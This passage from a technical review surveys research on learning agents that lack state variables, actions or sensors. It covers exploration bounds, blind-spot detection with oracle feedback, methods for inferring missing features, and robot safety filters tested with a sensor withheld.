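With the faster decline, the agent's chance of finding the action never exceeds one half, however long it searches. Halpern and colleagues show that this holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what its reward is.

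Their general condition depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts. If each term is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior. If the sum grows without limit, their algorithm, URMAX, eventually achieves near-optimal behavior. Learning in polynomial time is possible if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, while slower growth can make the time exponential.

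URMAX stops exploring a state once the running sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With 100 states, a 5 percent tolerance and a constant 1 percent chance of discovery, it makes 899 attempts in each state.

The agent needs to know the discovery probability to apply this rule, and designers will seldom have a reliable figure for things nobody has thought of. The model also assumes exploring is safer than it often is. The explore action itself changes nothing, but URMAX learns what a newly found action does by trying it many times, and even one try by a robot arm could injure a person nearby. The model also doesn't help an agent that doesn't suspect anything is missing. Halpern and colleagues set that case aside because such an agent has no reason to explore.

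They also consider missing states less of a problem than missing actions. An agent that reaches a new state can add it to its list and continue with standard methods.

### Assigning a value to an unfamiliar state

Zhu, Yang and colleagues study the case where the set of actions is fixed but the set of states is not. Their agent learns in episodes of H steps, each starting in the same known state, and estimates the value of each action in each state it knows. When it reaches an unknown state, the method starts with the average estimates over the known states and improves them from experience.

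Their main theorem concerns regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over T episodes compared with an agent that knew every state and followed the best policy from the start. With S states and A actions, regret is very probably no more than the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The last term is the extra loss from discovering the states along the way. Since T appears only under a square root, the average loss per episode tends to zero as the agent keeps practicing.

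This guarantee is useful only in the long run. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 6 million, even without the constants and logarithms it omits. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, an agent that earned no reward would lose at most 100,000 over those episodes, so the theorem does not yet rule out any outcome.

The proof also requires every action in every state to have a minimum chance of leading to each state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a 5 percent overall chance of failure, that minimum is about 0.4 percent. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 steps would meet the requirement only after about 17 million episodes. Where the assumption holds, the agent very probably discovers all the states within the first √T episodes. It must enter a state to discover it, even a lethal one, and the next episode then starts as usual. Average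 regret can be low even if any single episode goes as badly as possible.

The average is a deliberately generous guess. Zhu, Yang and colleagues assume that undiscovered states are very probably worth no more than the average known state, and they call this the "homeland condition". The learning method needs estimates that are not too low, and under this condition the average is high enough. They show that multiplying the average by any number below 1 can make it too low, so a designer who lowers the guess out of caution may lose the guarantee.

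An action's average value in known states is a poor guide to the agent's first decision in a dangerous place. On arrival, the agent takes the action with the highest average. If proceeding is worth 9 on average and stopping is worth 5, it proceeds, even though proceeding might be worth 0 in the new state. The agent's unfamiliarity with the state has no effect on the choice.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how many unfamiliar states are dangerous. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, proceeding is worthwhile on average only if fewer than 1 in 1,001 of them are catastrophic. A designer might be able to show this for a warehouse, but hardly for public roads. An agent that instead stops the first time it encounters each of 100 new states gives up a total gain of at most 100, a tenth of the loss from one catastrophe, provided that stopping is itself safe. It would still need an oracle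 or another sensor to find out whether it could proceed next time.

### When the missing item is a variable

Both of these learning models rely on the agent noticing that it has found something new. The driving agent gets no such signal when an ambulance approaches from behind, because it lacks a variable for the ambulance. Adding that variable would split every state the agent already knows into one with an ambulance and one without.

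Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering a new outcome from discovering a new action. They define a state by the outcome that each available action would have, so two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states and leaves the original four intact. Discovering a third action instead splits each original state in two, giving eight. The ratio rule then applies to the total probability of each pair. If "clear road" was twice as likely as "blocked road", the two versions of "clear road" together remain twice as likely as the two versions of "blocked road". The rule does not determine how to divide the probability within a pair.

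Adding the new variable doesn't split the agent's learned values either. In the hazard example, long experience would put the value of proceeding at 0.8999, an average over the safe and hazardous cases. If the agent has never met the hazard, its estimate is 1, which is based only on safe cases and gives no information about hazardous ones. Copying that estimate to both cases would give the agent the new variable but leave its behavior unchanged.

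By the indistinguishability argument, the agent can't discover such a variable from observations that are the same with and without the hazard, but differences in reward may reveal it. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) mentions an earlier method by McCallum and Ballard that gradually separates states when they yield different rewards. If the hazard is rare, though, the agent doesn't receive a different reward until the accident happens.

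*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* has the agent learn about unforeseen variables from an expert's advice. The agent reached the best policy in problems with about a million states, roughly what 20 yes-or-no variables produce. An earlier robot-motion application of Halpern and colleagues' approach, which relied on random discovery, had about 1,000 states. The expert has to be aware of the variable already, so the method would work for ambulances but not for a hazard that nobody has identified.

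### A category for "something else"

A designer could instead include a catch-all possibility in the model from the start. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends this approach and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory then doesn't need to be amended, because each discovery only refines a possibility already in the model. In the traffic example, the agent would begin with 57 percent for congestion, 28.5 for roadworks, 9.5 for a broken-down car and 5 for "something else". On learning about ambulances, it might move 1 of those 5 points to "ambulance" and leave 4 in the catch-all. The other probabilities would not change, so their ratios would stay the same without a special rule.

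The catch-all lets the agent represent, crudely, that it may be missing something, which gives it a reason to value checking. But the catch-all requires several numbers that are hard to justify. One is how much probability to reserve for it, although operating records can sometimes help to estimate the chance of meeting a new type of event.

The designer also has to assume how well "something else" predicts each observation, because the right figure can't be derived from a description that contains no details. Suppose traffic does something odd that each named explanation would produce once in 1,000 cases. If the designer assumes that "something else" would produce it once in 100 cases, the probability of "something else" rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. If the designer assumes once in 10,000, that probability falls to about 0.5 percent.

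The agent also has to know what its actions are worth when "something else" is true. If acting normally gains 1 but loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, a 5 percent reserve would stop the agent permanently if more than about 1 in 50 of the unnamed possibilities were catastrophic. A designer can shrink the reserve until the agent acts again, but the reserve will never grow in response to an ambulance that doesn't change any of the agent's observations.

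## Simulated agents with a feature removed

When an agent can't observe an ambulance, someone who can see it can still reveal the blind spot by judging the agent's actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues based their 2018 method on this idea. They trained agents in two simple games, moved them to altered versions with a variable the agents could not observe, and had an oracle judge their actions there. Because the researchers had chosen the hidden variable, they knew where the blind spots were and could check how many the method found.

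*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Horvitz, 2017) described a precursor to the method for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe that precursor as grouping similar inputs, then directing its checks toward the groups where the classifier is most likely to be wrong. It doesn't carry over directly to agents, because an agent's actions influence which states it meets, several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and a single rare mistake can be catastrophic.

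### Two games with a hidden variable

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. It observes its own position and the fruit's position, and in training it earns more the closer it is to the fruit. In the altered game, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent earns more by staying away from bad fruit and loses 100 if it is directly underneath, but it has no variable for whether a fruit is bad.

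In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It observes the heights of the pipes, its own height and speed, and the distance to the next pipe. Training rewards it for flying high and then swooping down to the gap. In the altered game, some pipes are copper, and copper pipes close to the ground cause strong winds. Flying high near those pipes carries a penalty of 100, but the agent can't observe what a pipe is made of.

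The formal definition of a blind spot applies to both games. Let π(o) be the action that the agent's policy chooses for observation o. Let A(s, a) be 1 if the oracle finds action a unacceptable in state s, and 0 if it finds it acceptable. Then o is a blind spot if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one state s that produces o

The oracle in these experiments was a program that had learned the altered game while able to see the hidden variable. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient version rejected only the worst 5 percent of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30 percent in FlappyBird.

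### Why the oracle's labels are noisy

The oracle judges states, but the agent can only record each judgment under the observation it sees. When the paddle is under a fruit, the label is "acceptable" if the fruit is good and "unacceptable" if it is bad, but the agent records both labels under the same observation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. An observation that has received only "acceptable" labels may therefore still be unsafe.

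A different error, called action mismatch noise, arises when the oracle plays the game itself and the agent only watches. The agent can compare the oracle's action with the one it would have taken, but both may be acceptable even when they differ. If the agent counts every difference as a mistake, it will mark safe observations as blind spots.

The researchers compared three practical ways of collecting labels:

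- **Corrections.** The agent plays, and the oracle interrupts whenever the agent chooses an unacceptable action.
- **Demonstrations.** The oracle plays, and the agent counts every difference between their actions as a mistake.
- **Reviewed demonstrations.** The oracle plays and afterwards judges each action on which the agent would have differed. This removes the action mismatch noise.

They also had the oracle label randomly chosen states, as a benchmark. Nobody would supervise a real agent that way.

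### From labels to a map of blind spots

The method turns these labels into a map that gives each observation a probability of being a blind spot.

1. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which dates from 1979, combines the labels for each observation. It starts by treating the share of "unacceptable" labels as the probability of a blind spot. From these guesses it estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label. It then uses those rates to revise the guesses, and repeats until they stop changing.
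2. A random forest, which is a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict blind spots from the variables the agent can observe. This extends the map to observations that have no labels. Because blind spots are scarce, the method repeats them in the training data until they are as numerous as safe observations.
3. That repetition makes blind spots look more common than they are. The method therefore sets aside 30 percent of the data and picks a probability threshold at which the share of observations it flags there matches the share that Dawid-Skene estimated.
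4. In the altered game, the agent follows its original policy until it reaches a flagged observation. It then asks the oracle what to do, does it, and carries on.

The policy itself never changes.

To illustrate the first step with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm estimates that 10 percent of observations are blind spots and that a blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label 30 percent of the time. If the labels come from corrections, one "unacceptable" label raises the probability of a blind spot to 100 percent. Ten "acceptable" labels in a row lower it from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent.

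### How much the map helped

The table gives the results for FlappyBird.

| How the agent decided when to ask | Strict oracle: reward | Share of decisions asked about | Lenient oracle: reward | Share of decisions asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never asked | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Map from corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Map from demonstrations | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
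| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |

With a lenient oracle, the map from corrections closed 58 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking, while the agent asked about only 14 percent of its decisions. But a score of −125 still means more than one 100-point penalty in an average game. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that their classifier treats a needless question as just as bad as a missed blind spot. Lowering the threshold would lead to more questions and fewer penalties.

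The map from reviewed demonstrations did worse than no map, even though its labels were more accurate than those from ordinary demonstrations. It did worse because the demonstrations cover only positions the oracle reaches when it plays. In Catcher, the oracle moves away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations show bad fruit only at a distance. In those positions, the agent would step toward the fruit. A lenient oracle accepts this on review, because one step toward a distant fruit does little harm, and the map then marks these positions as safe. The agent keeps approaching until it reaches positions that no demonstration covered, where the map gives no warning. The same problem occurred in FlappyBird. The review marked the start of the approach to a copper pipe as safe, so the agent didn't ask and flew high.

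Without the review, the agent treats every difference from the oracle as a danger. It asks the oracle while the bad fruit is still far away, the oracle tells it to move away, and it never gets near the positions it knows nothing about. This caution partly makes up for its poor map.

The maps' accuracy in Catcher shows the same gap in coverage. The researchers measured it by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a map flags most blind spots and few safe observations. With a lenient oracle, and counting only labeled observations, the score was 0.83 for randomly chosen states, 0.64 for corrections, 0.21 for demonstrations and 0.08 for reviewed demonstrations. Training a driving agent on recordings of careful human drivers would have the same weakness, because careful drivers seldom get into the situations where the agent most needs a label.

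### Blind spots must correlate with something visible

The second step of the method works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, an assumption that Ramakrishnan and colleagues state explicitly. An agent that can't recognize an ambulance may still register a vehicle's size and color, and could learn to ask for help near large white vehicles. Both games contain such a clue. Bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the dangerous copper pipes are those close to the ground.

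Even then, the agent can't tell from the map whether the fruit above it is bad, because the map uses the same observations as the policy. The map only shows where it is worth asking the oracle, whose answer supplies the missing information.

Neither game tests what happens without a clue, but the theory gives a rough prediction. If bad fruit fell evenly across the screen, the agent would have to ask about every fruit it got close to. In the earlier example, where a hazard is present once in 10,000 decisions and nothing indicates it, the map must flag every decision or none. Flagging every decision is worthwhile only if the penalty for each question is less than 0.1, the value of a perfect sensor.

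The map would probably flag none, because even a thousand labels would most likely all be "acceptable". Dawid-Skene also estimates a single rate of "unacceptable" labels for all blind spots. If common hazards have set that rate at 30 percent, ten "acceptable" labels will almost rule out a blind spot whose hazard has odds of 1 in 10,000, even though they are practically no evidence about it. The method therefore suits hazards that an oracle will meet many times during labeling better than rare ones.

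### Imperfect oracles and half-trained agents

The 2018 experiments were based on the assumptions that the oracle always demonstrates the best action and that the agent has fully mastered the training game. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, an extended journal version, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) restate the problem as a POMDP and drop both assumptions. Their imperfect oracle picks randomly among acceptable actions. The results are for Catcher, with 50,000 labels from demonstrations.

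| Oracle's actions | Agent's training | Accuracy of combined labels | Reward | Share of decisions asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Complete | 48% | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable | Complete | 93% | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best | Cut short | 39% | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable | Cut short | 94% | 17.7 | 9% |

An imperfect oracle nearly doubled the accuracy of the labels. When the oracle always plays the best action, it never differs from the agent on the left half of the screen but sometimes differs harmlessly on the right. Dawid-Skene then separates the left half from everything else and labels many safe observations as blind spots. If the oracle varies its play, harmless differences occur everywhere, and blind spots stand out because they have many more differences than safe observations do.

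Yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the method set its threshold too high and the agent asked too rarely. With both assumptions relaxed, the labels improved, but the agent earned less than half the original reward and asked roughly a third as often. The paper's abstract says that relaxing the assumptions helped the models perform better, which is true only of the labels. To fix the problem, the researchers used a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations, which lead to a more cautious estimate of how common blind spots are, and the rest on varied ones.

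The journal version also makes better use of corrections. The oracle interrupts before the agent reaches the worst positions, so those positions never get labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated where each rejected action would have led and marked the next few observations as unacceptable too. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent continue uncorrected, which would be too dangerous outside a game. Adding corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also raised the reward in both games.

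All of these oracles were programs that answered instantly. The researchers list tests with people as future work. They expect human corrections to arrive late, so the agent would have to work out which of its recent actions the person objected to.

### Working out which feature is missing

An engineer choosing a sensor needs to know which variable an agent lacks, but a map of blind spots shows only where the agent needs help. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, infer the missing variable from the agent's behavior. An observer who knows the full state and the best policy watches an agent that may not see every variable. They assume that the agent fills in a value for each variable it can't see, takes the best action for the resulting state, and occasionally acts at random. The observer calculates how probable the recorded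 behavior would be for every combination of invisible variables and every rate of random action, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each combination.

The model was tested on a color-blind agent in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent's task was to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it treated every object as green, and 10 percent of its actions were random. From 100 recorded decisions, the model assigned a 70 percent probability to the correct explanation, that the agent saw its distance from the object but not the object's color. Its estimate of the rate of random actions was less accurate, at 40 percent instead of 10 percent.

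That second estimate matters because randomness and blindness can explain the same mistakes. Suppose half of all random moves bring the agent closer to the object. If 10 percent of actions are random, an agent that sees color will approach a red object 5 percent of the time and a color-blind one 95 percent of the time. Three approaches in a row then favor color-blindness by 6,859 to 1. If 40 percent are random, the rates are 20 and 80 percent, and three approaches favor it by only 64 to 1. Assuming too little randomness therefore overstates the evidence for blindness. When 30 percent of the agent's actions were random but the researchers fixed the model's rate at 1 percent, the model attributed the stray moves to blind spots that didn't exist.

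The same paper includes a test with people. Participants studied three recipes for two minutes and then made 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24 percent of their actions were errors, and confusing salt with sugar accounted for about 7 percentage points of that. The model identified exactly those two ingredients about 30 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for guessing, but an engineer relying on its answer would still usually have been wrong.

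Narita's *Identifying Missing Features in State Representation for Safe Decision-Making* addressed the same problem at a 2021 workshop on collaboration between people and AI.

A robot can also look for missing features by noticing when its supervisor seems inconsistent. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulated a campus delivery robot that asks a person for permission at doors and crosswalks. At first its model records only whether a door is open or closed. If the person approves half of its requests to open closed doors, the answers look random. The robot then searches its unused sensor data for a variable that correlates with the answers. Once it adds door size, it may find that the person approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one. Before keeping a new variable, the robot checks that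 it improves predictions on held-out data.

Basich and colleagues made the robot's task harder by making 5 percent of the person's answers random and by painting the doors of one building so that color matched size exactly. On varied delivery routes, the robot found the variables the person was actually using and learned to choose the right degree of independence in nearly every state, while a robot that couldn't add variables hardly improved. When the robot repeated a single route, it passed only one crosswalk, where visibility never varied, so it never discovered that visibility mattered at crosswalks.

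Both methods choose variables from an existing list. The observer in the 2021 model has to know every variable that matters, and the delivery robot can only add variables that its sensors already supply. A physical robot without a suitable sensor would have nothing to add. It could still detect that its supervisor's answers looked random, which the driving agent cannot do, and an engineer could then look for the cause.

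### Estimating how much is missing

Sometimes the aim is only to find out whether a set of records omits something important, for instance before training an agent on it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for everyone else. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions. If the records omit blood pressure, it would infer that B is better and that the doctors were mistaken in the quarter of cases where they chose A.

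Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors were right. They first find the single reward function that best explains all the decisions and hold it fixed. Then, for each patient, they look for the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the remaining decisions look right too. The average size of these adjustments measures how much relevant information the records lack, but doesn't identify the missing variable.

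In simulated navigation tasks, the measure was 1.2 and 1.1 when one hidden yes-or-no variable controlled the route and 2.7 when two did. In a cancer-treatment simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more variables. In real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, it was 5.63 with all the recorded variables and 13.56 with only the time and some variables that predict treatment poorly. Hiding those weak variables as well left it almost unchanged, at 13.66, so the measure seems to respond to how relevant the hidden variables are and not just to how many there are.

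The figure of 5.63 is hard to interpret. Doctors may have acted on unrecorded things they saw at the bedside, disagreed with one another, or made mistakes. The method counts all of these as missing information because it assumes the decisions were close to optimal.

### Missing features that do no harm

Not every missing variable creates a blind spot. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, trained agents by Q-learning in a grid of four squares with a hidden "mode". When the mode had no effect, the agent earned an average reward of 9.79. When one of the two modes reversed the controls, so that "right" moved the agent left, it earned 7.06.

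Q-learning can fail with a missing variable even when that variable doesn't affect which action is best. In Whitehead and Ballard's chain, moving right was best in both of the positions that looked alike, and Q-learning still failed to settle. Bleile concludes that Q-learning succeeds if and only if the missing variable doesn't affect the best action, but Bleile's successful run doesn't test a case like Whitehead and Ballard's, because its hidden mode affected neither the rewards nor the movements.

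Other recent work separates missing variables from related problems. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for agents in unpredictable environments, has one category for environments that show the state in a different form, such as a screen image, and another for environments that leave out state variables. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) deals with variables that are sometimes absent, like a heart rate that nobody entered in a patient's chart. The agent sees a marker in place of the value, so it knows the heart rate is missing and can plan around the gap, whereas the driving agent gets no such marker for an ambulance.

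### Forty of 66 cybersecurity papers

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to practical problems often leave this kind of gap in their simulators. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that use deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity tasks such as detecting intrusions, defending networks and finding vulnerabilities. Information in this field is often incomplete because attackers conceal what they do. For example, a defending agent may not be able to observe that an intruder already has a stolen password.

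They also tested how much a gap can hurt performance, using Link, an agent that looks for places where an attacker could insert hostile code into a web page. Link's designers had used a single variable for several kinds of page element, including images, video and audio, so different attacks could look identical to the agent. McFadden and colleagues gave each kind its own variable, which raised the total from 47 to 53. The share of vulnerabilities the agent found, averaged over 20 training runs, rose from 75.2 to 85.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0, overlap a good deal, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 10 points.

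For the review, two people independently checked each paper for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state but the researchers treat it as seeing everything. When the evidence was ambiguous, they chose the milder verdict. They found a clear problem in 20 papers and a lesser one in another 20. The other 26 either dealt with the issue or had a task in which it didn't arise. In 8 of the 40 papers with a problem, the researchers acknowledged it but did nothing to mitigate it.

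## Robot experiments with a missing sensor

Researchers can create a blind spot in a physical robot by withholding a sensor. They record the same events with two sensors, train one controller on both recordings and another on only one, and compare the results. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, using a robot arm in two tasks, heating wax and pouring rice. They were testing safety filters, which check each action the robot's normal policy proposes and switch to a fallback if they predict a failure.

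### Predicting failure with a world model

The filter makes its predictions with a latent world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how the robot's actions change its sensor readings. An encoder compresses recent observations into a latent state, which in the wax task is a list of 544 numbers. Another part of the network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns latent states back into images so that training can compare predictions with the recorded images. A classifier learns from labeled examples to give each latent state z a safety score, ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is unsafe.

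Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used this kind of model to prevent failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Their filter gives each latent state a value, V(z), which is the lowest safety score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Apart from a slight discount for later steps,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), highest V reachable with the next action}

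A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. The normal policy keeps control as long as its next action leads to a value above a small margin. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value.

All of this depends on what the latent state, a learned state abstraction, contains. The failure labels train the encoder to keep information that indicates danger, but the encoder can't keep information that is missing from its input.

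Kim and colleagues distinguish two resulting problems. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not show whether the situation is unsafe now, as when overheated wax looks like warm wax. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure only after it has happened. This occurs with an opaque bottle, because a camera can see rice on the table but not in the bottle.

### Heating wax

The arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. For training, Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs with a color camera and an infrared camera while a person moved the arm up and down. They counted the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75, or about 77°C. By then some of the wax had usually melted visibly, so the color images showed some evidence of overheating.

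In each trial, the normal policy held the pan in place. The filter with both cameras lifted it in all 20 trials. The filter with only the color camera lifted it in 3 and left it on the hot plate in the other 17 (85 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals for the lifting rates are wide (80 to 100 percent and 4 to 39 percent) but do not overlap.

A simulation by the same researchers suggests why the fallback policy left the pan where it was. In the simulation, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot patch of ground, but the color image shows the damage only after it drives off. The filter trained on color images stopped the vehicle on the patch because the world model predicted no failure as long as it stayed there. The filter with infrared accelerated off the patch before the vehicle overheated. A hidden factor can therefore make a supposedly cautious fallback harmful, as well as delay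 an alarm.

### How much a sensor reveals about danger

Kim and colleagues propose a way to detect an estimation gap from recordings, before anyone deploys the filter. It measures the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 for a useless sensor to 1 for a perfect one.

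| Wax task | Color | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the label | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |

The color camera is only somewhat less accurate than the infrared one, but accuracy can be misleading. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 images are unsafe. Labeling every image "safe" is 85 percent accurate but removes no uncertainty. If a visible clue appears in 50 of the unsafe images and none of the safe ones, using it raises accuracy to 90 percent but removes only 24 percent of the uncertainty and misses two-thirds of the unsafe images.

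The true H(Y | X) is unknown, so Kim and colleagues train a simple predictor on the encoder's output and use its average error, measured as cross-entropy, in place of H(Y | X). No predictor can do better than the true probabilities, so the resulting score is a lower bound, and a low score could also mean that the predictor is poor. The wax results come from only four test recordings. The simulation had 400 and gave a similar contrast, with scores of 0.182 for color and 0.909 for infrared.

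The calculation also requires a safety label for every recording, and in the wax task those labels came from the infrared camera. An engineer can therefore use the calculation to decide whether a cheaper sensor is good enough for a known hazard, but not to discover a hazard that nobody has labeled.

### Training with a sensor the robot won't have

One remedy uses infrared in training only. The world model receives color images but has to reconstruct both the color and the infrared images.

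| Filter receives | Training reconstructs | Lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Color and infrared | Color and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Color | Color and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The extra training restored lifting completely, but the timing stayed poor. The filter that received infrared usually intervened just before the limit of 0.75. The filter trained with infrared but run without it intervened earlier on average and at much more variable temperatures.

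This fits the indistinguishability argument. Training did not add information to the color images, and the share of uncertainty removed was still only 0.15. But the robot can choose the right fallback without knowing the temperature. It only has to learn that lifting the pan reduces the risk, because lifting is safe whether the wax is hot or cool. Pan and colleagues' flying robot similarly reached an altitude that was safe whichever way its beacon was wrong.

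The result also limits what the mutual-information test can predict. Of two filters with low scores, one lifted the pan 3 times and the other 20 times. A low score means that the filter can't judge when to intervene, but not necessarily that it will do the wrong thing when it intervenes.

In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with touch. They trained a "teacher" policy that used cameras and touch sensors, then trained a camera-only "student" to match its actions and internal signals. On four tasks with a real arm, including inserting a USB plug and wiping a board, the student succeeded in 72.5 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary camera-only policy and 76.25 percent for the teacher.

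On some simulated tasks, however, the student gained almost nothing. Adding touch raised the success rate for inserting an object into a hole from 25 to 85 percent, but the student stayed at 25. When the task was to classify a grasped object, the rates were 48 percent with cameras alone, 99 with touch and 51 for the student. Yang and colleagues say they can't distinguish the effects of missing information from those of shortcomings in the training. Missing information is a natural explanation for the classification result, since no single action is right for every kind of object.

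### Pouring rice

In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either filled with rice or empty. One world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor. The filter predicted the probability of a spill for each short sequence of actions and stopped the arm if that probability was too high.

On recorded runs, the two models seemed almost equally good at forecasting failures, with F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991. They disagreed in only about 1 percent of cases, and the model with touch was right in three-quarters of those. But when Kim and colleagues looked specifically at spills by having the robot tilt a filled bottle 50 times, the camera-only model frequently failed to predict them. For many of the action sequences that caused a spill, it gave a lower spill probability than the model with touch did.

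Their remedy was conformal calibration, which leaves the model alone and adjusts the threshold for stopping:

1. For each of the 50 recorded spills, note the highest spill probability that the model predicted for the actions that caused it.
2. Sort these 50 figures and use the sixth lowest as the threshold.
3. From then on, carry out a sequence of actions only if its highest predicted spill probability is below the threshold.

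If a new spill is like the recorded ones, its figure is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the sorted list. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6 in 51, or 11.8 percent, just under the researchers' 12 percent target. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | 0.02 | 0.24 |
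| Spilled from a filled bottle | 14% of 50 trials | 14% of 50 trials |
| Poured from an empty bottle | 18% of 50 trials | 60% of 50 trials |

Both filters kept the spill rate near the target, but the camera-only filter did so by stopping most pours. It wrongly allowed 14 percent of pours from filled bottles and wrongly stopped 82 percent of pours from empty ones. These error rates add up to 0.96, close to the total of 1 for an agent that can't tell filled bottles from empty ones. For the filter with touch, the error rates add up to 0.54.

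In the earlier example, a hazard is present once in 10,000 decisions and nothing indicates it. By the same calculation, a blind filter calibrated to let through only 12 percent of hazardous actions would have to let through only 12 percent of all actions. The average gain per decision would drop from 0.90 to 0.11.

Calibration also requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures for a target of δ, which is 99 for a target of 1 percent and 9,999 for 1 in 10,000. The guarantee applies only if future failures resemble those in the sample, so 50 spills from one kind of bottle provide little evidence about spills from a heavier or wider one.

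### A target that hides a missed hazard

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate how cautious a filter must be when its latent state is poor. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If a cell contains both safe and hazardous cases, the filter can reject the hazardous ones only by rejecting the safe ones too. The share of safe cases that fall in mixed cells, which they call the overlap, is therefore the smallest share the filter can reject while accepting no hazards in the data.

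The researchers tested this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that changed position between runs. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model's latent state did not retain it. They compared a filter based on that latent state with one that had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. They calibrated both filters, whose classifiers could make finer distinctions than the cells, to accept 2 percent of hazards.

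| | World model's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |

The first filter met its overall target but accepted 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. The target is an average over all hazards, so good performance near the walls, which never moved, offset poor performance near the block. A designer who checked only the overall figure would have considered both filters equally safe. Mootz and colleagues found the difference because they had placed the block themselves and could count its hazards separately.

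The separate encoder could help only because the images contained the block.

### Other robots with a sensor removed

Several other 2026 studies compared real robots with and without a sensor. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm try to pick up either the hot or the cold one of two identical water bottles. It succeeded in 32 percent of 50 trials with a color camera and 78 percent with a thermal camera added. With a depth camera added instead, the success rate was 24 percent, so the improvement did not come simply from having more input.

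Adding a safety filter that kept the arm away from known obstacles raised the color-only robot's success with the bottles to 42 percent. In the task of digging up a warm object buried in cat litter, the filter raised its success only from 14 to 16 percent, while the robot with color and thermal cameras and no filter succeeded 60 percent of the time. The filter checks only positions, so it can prevent collisions but can't locate the warm object.

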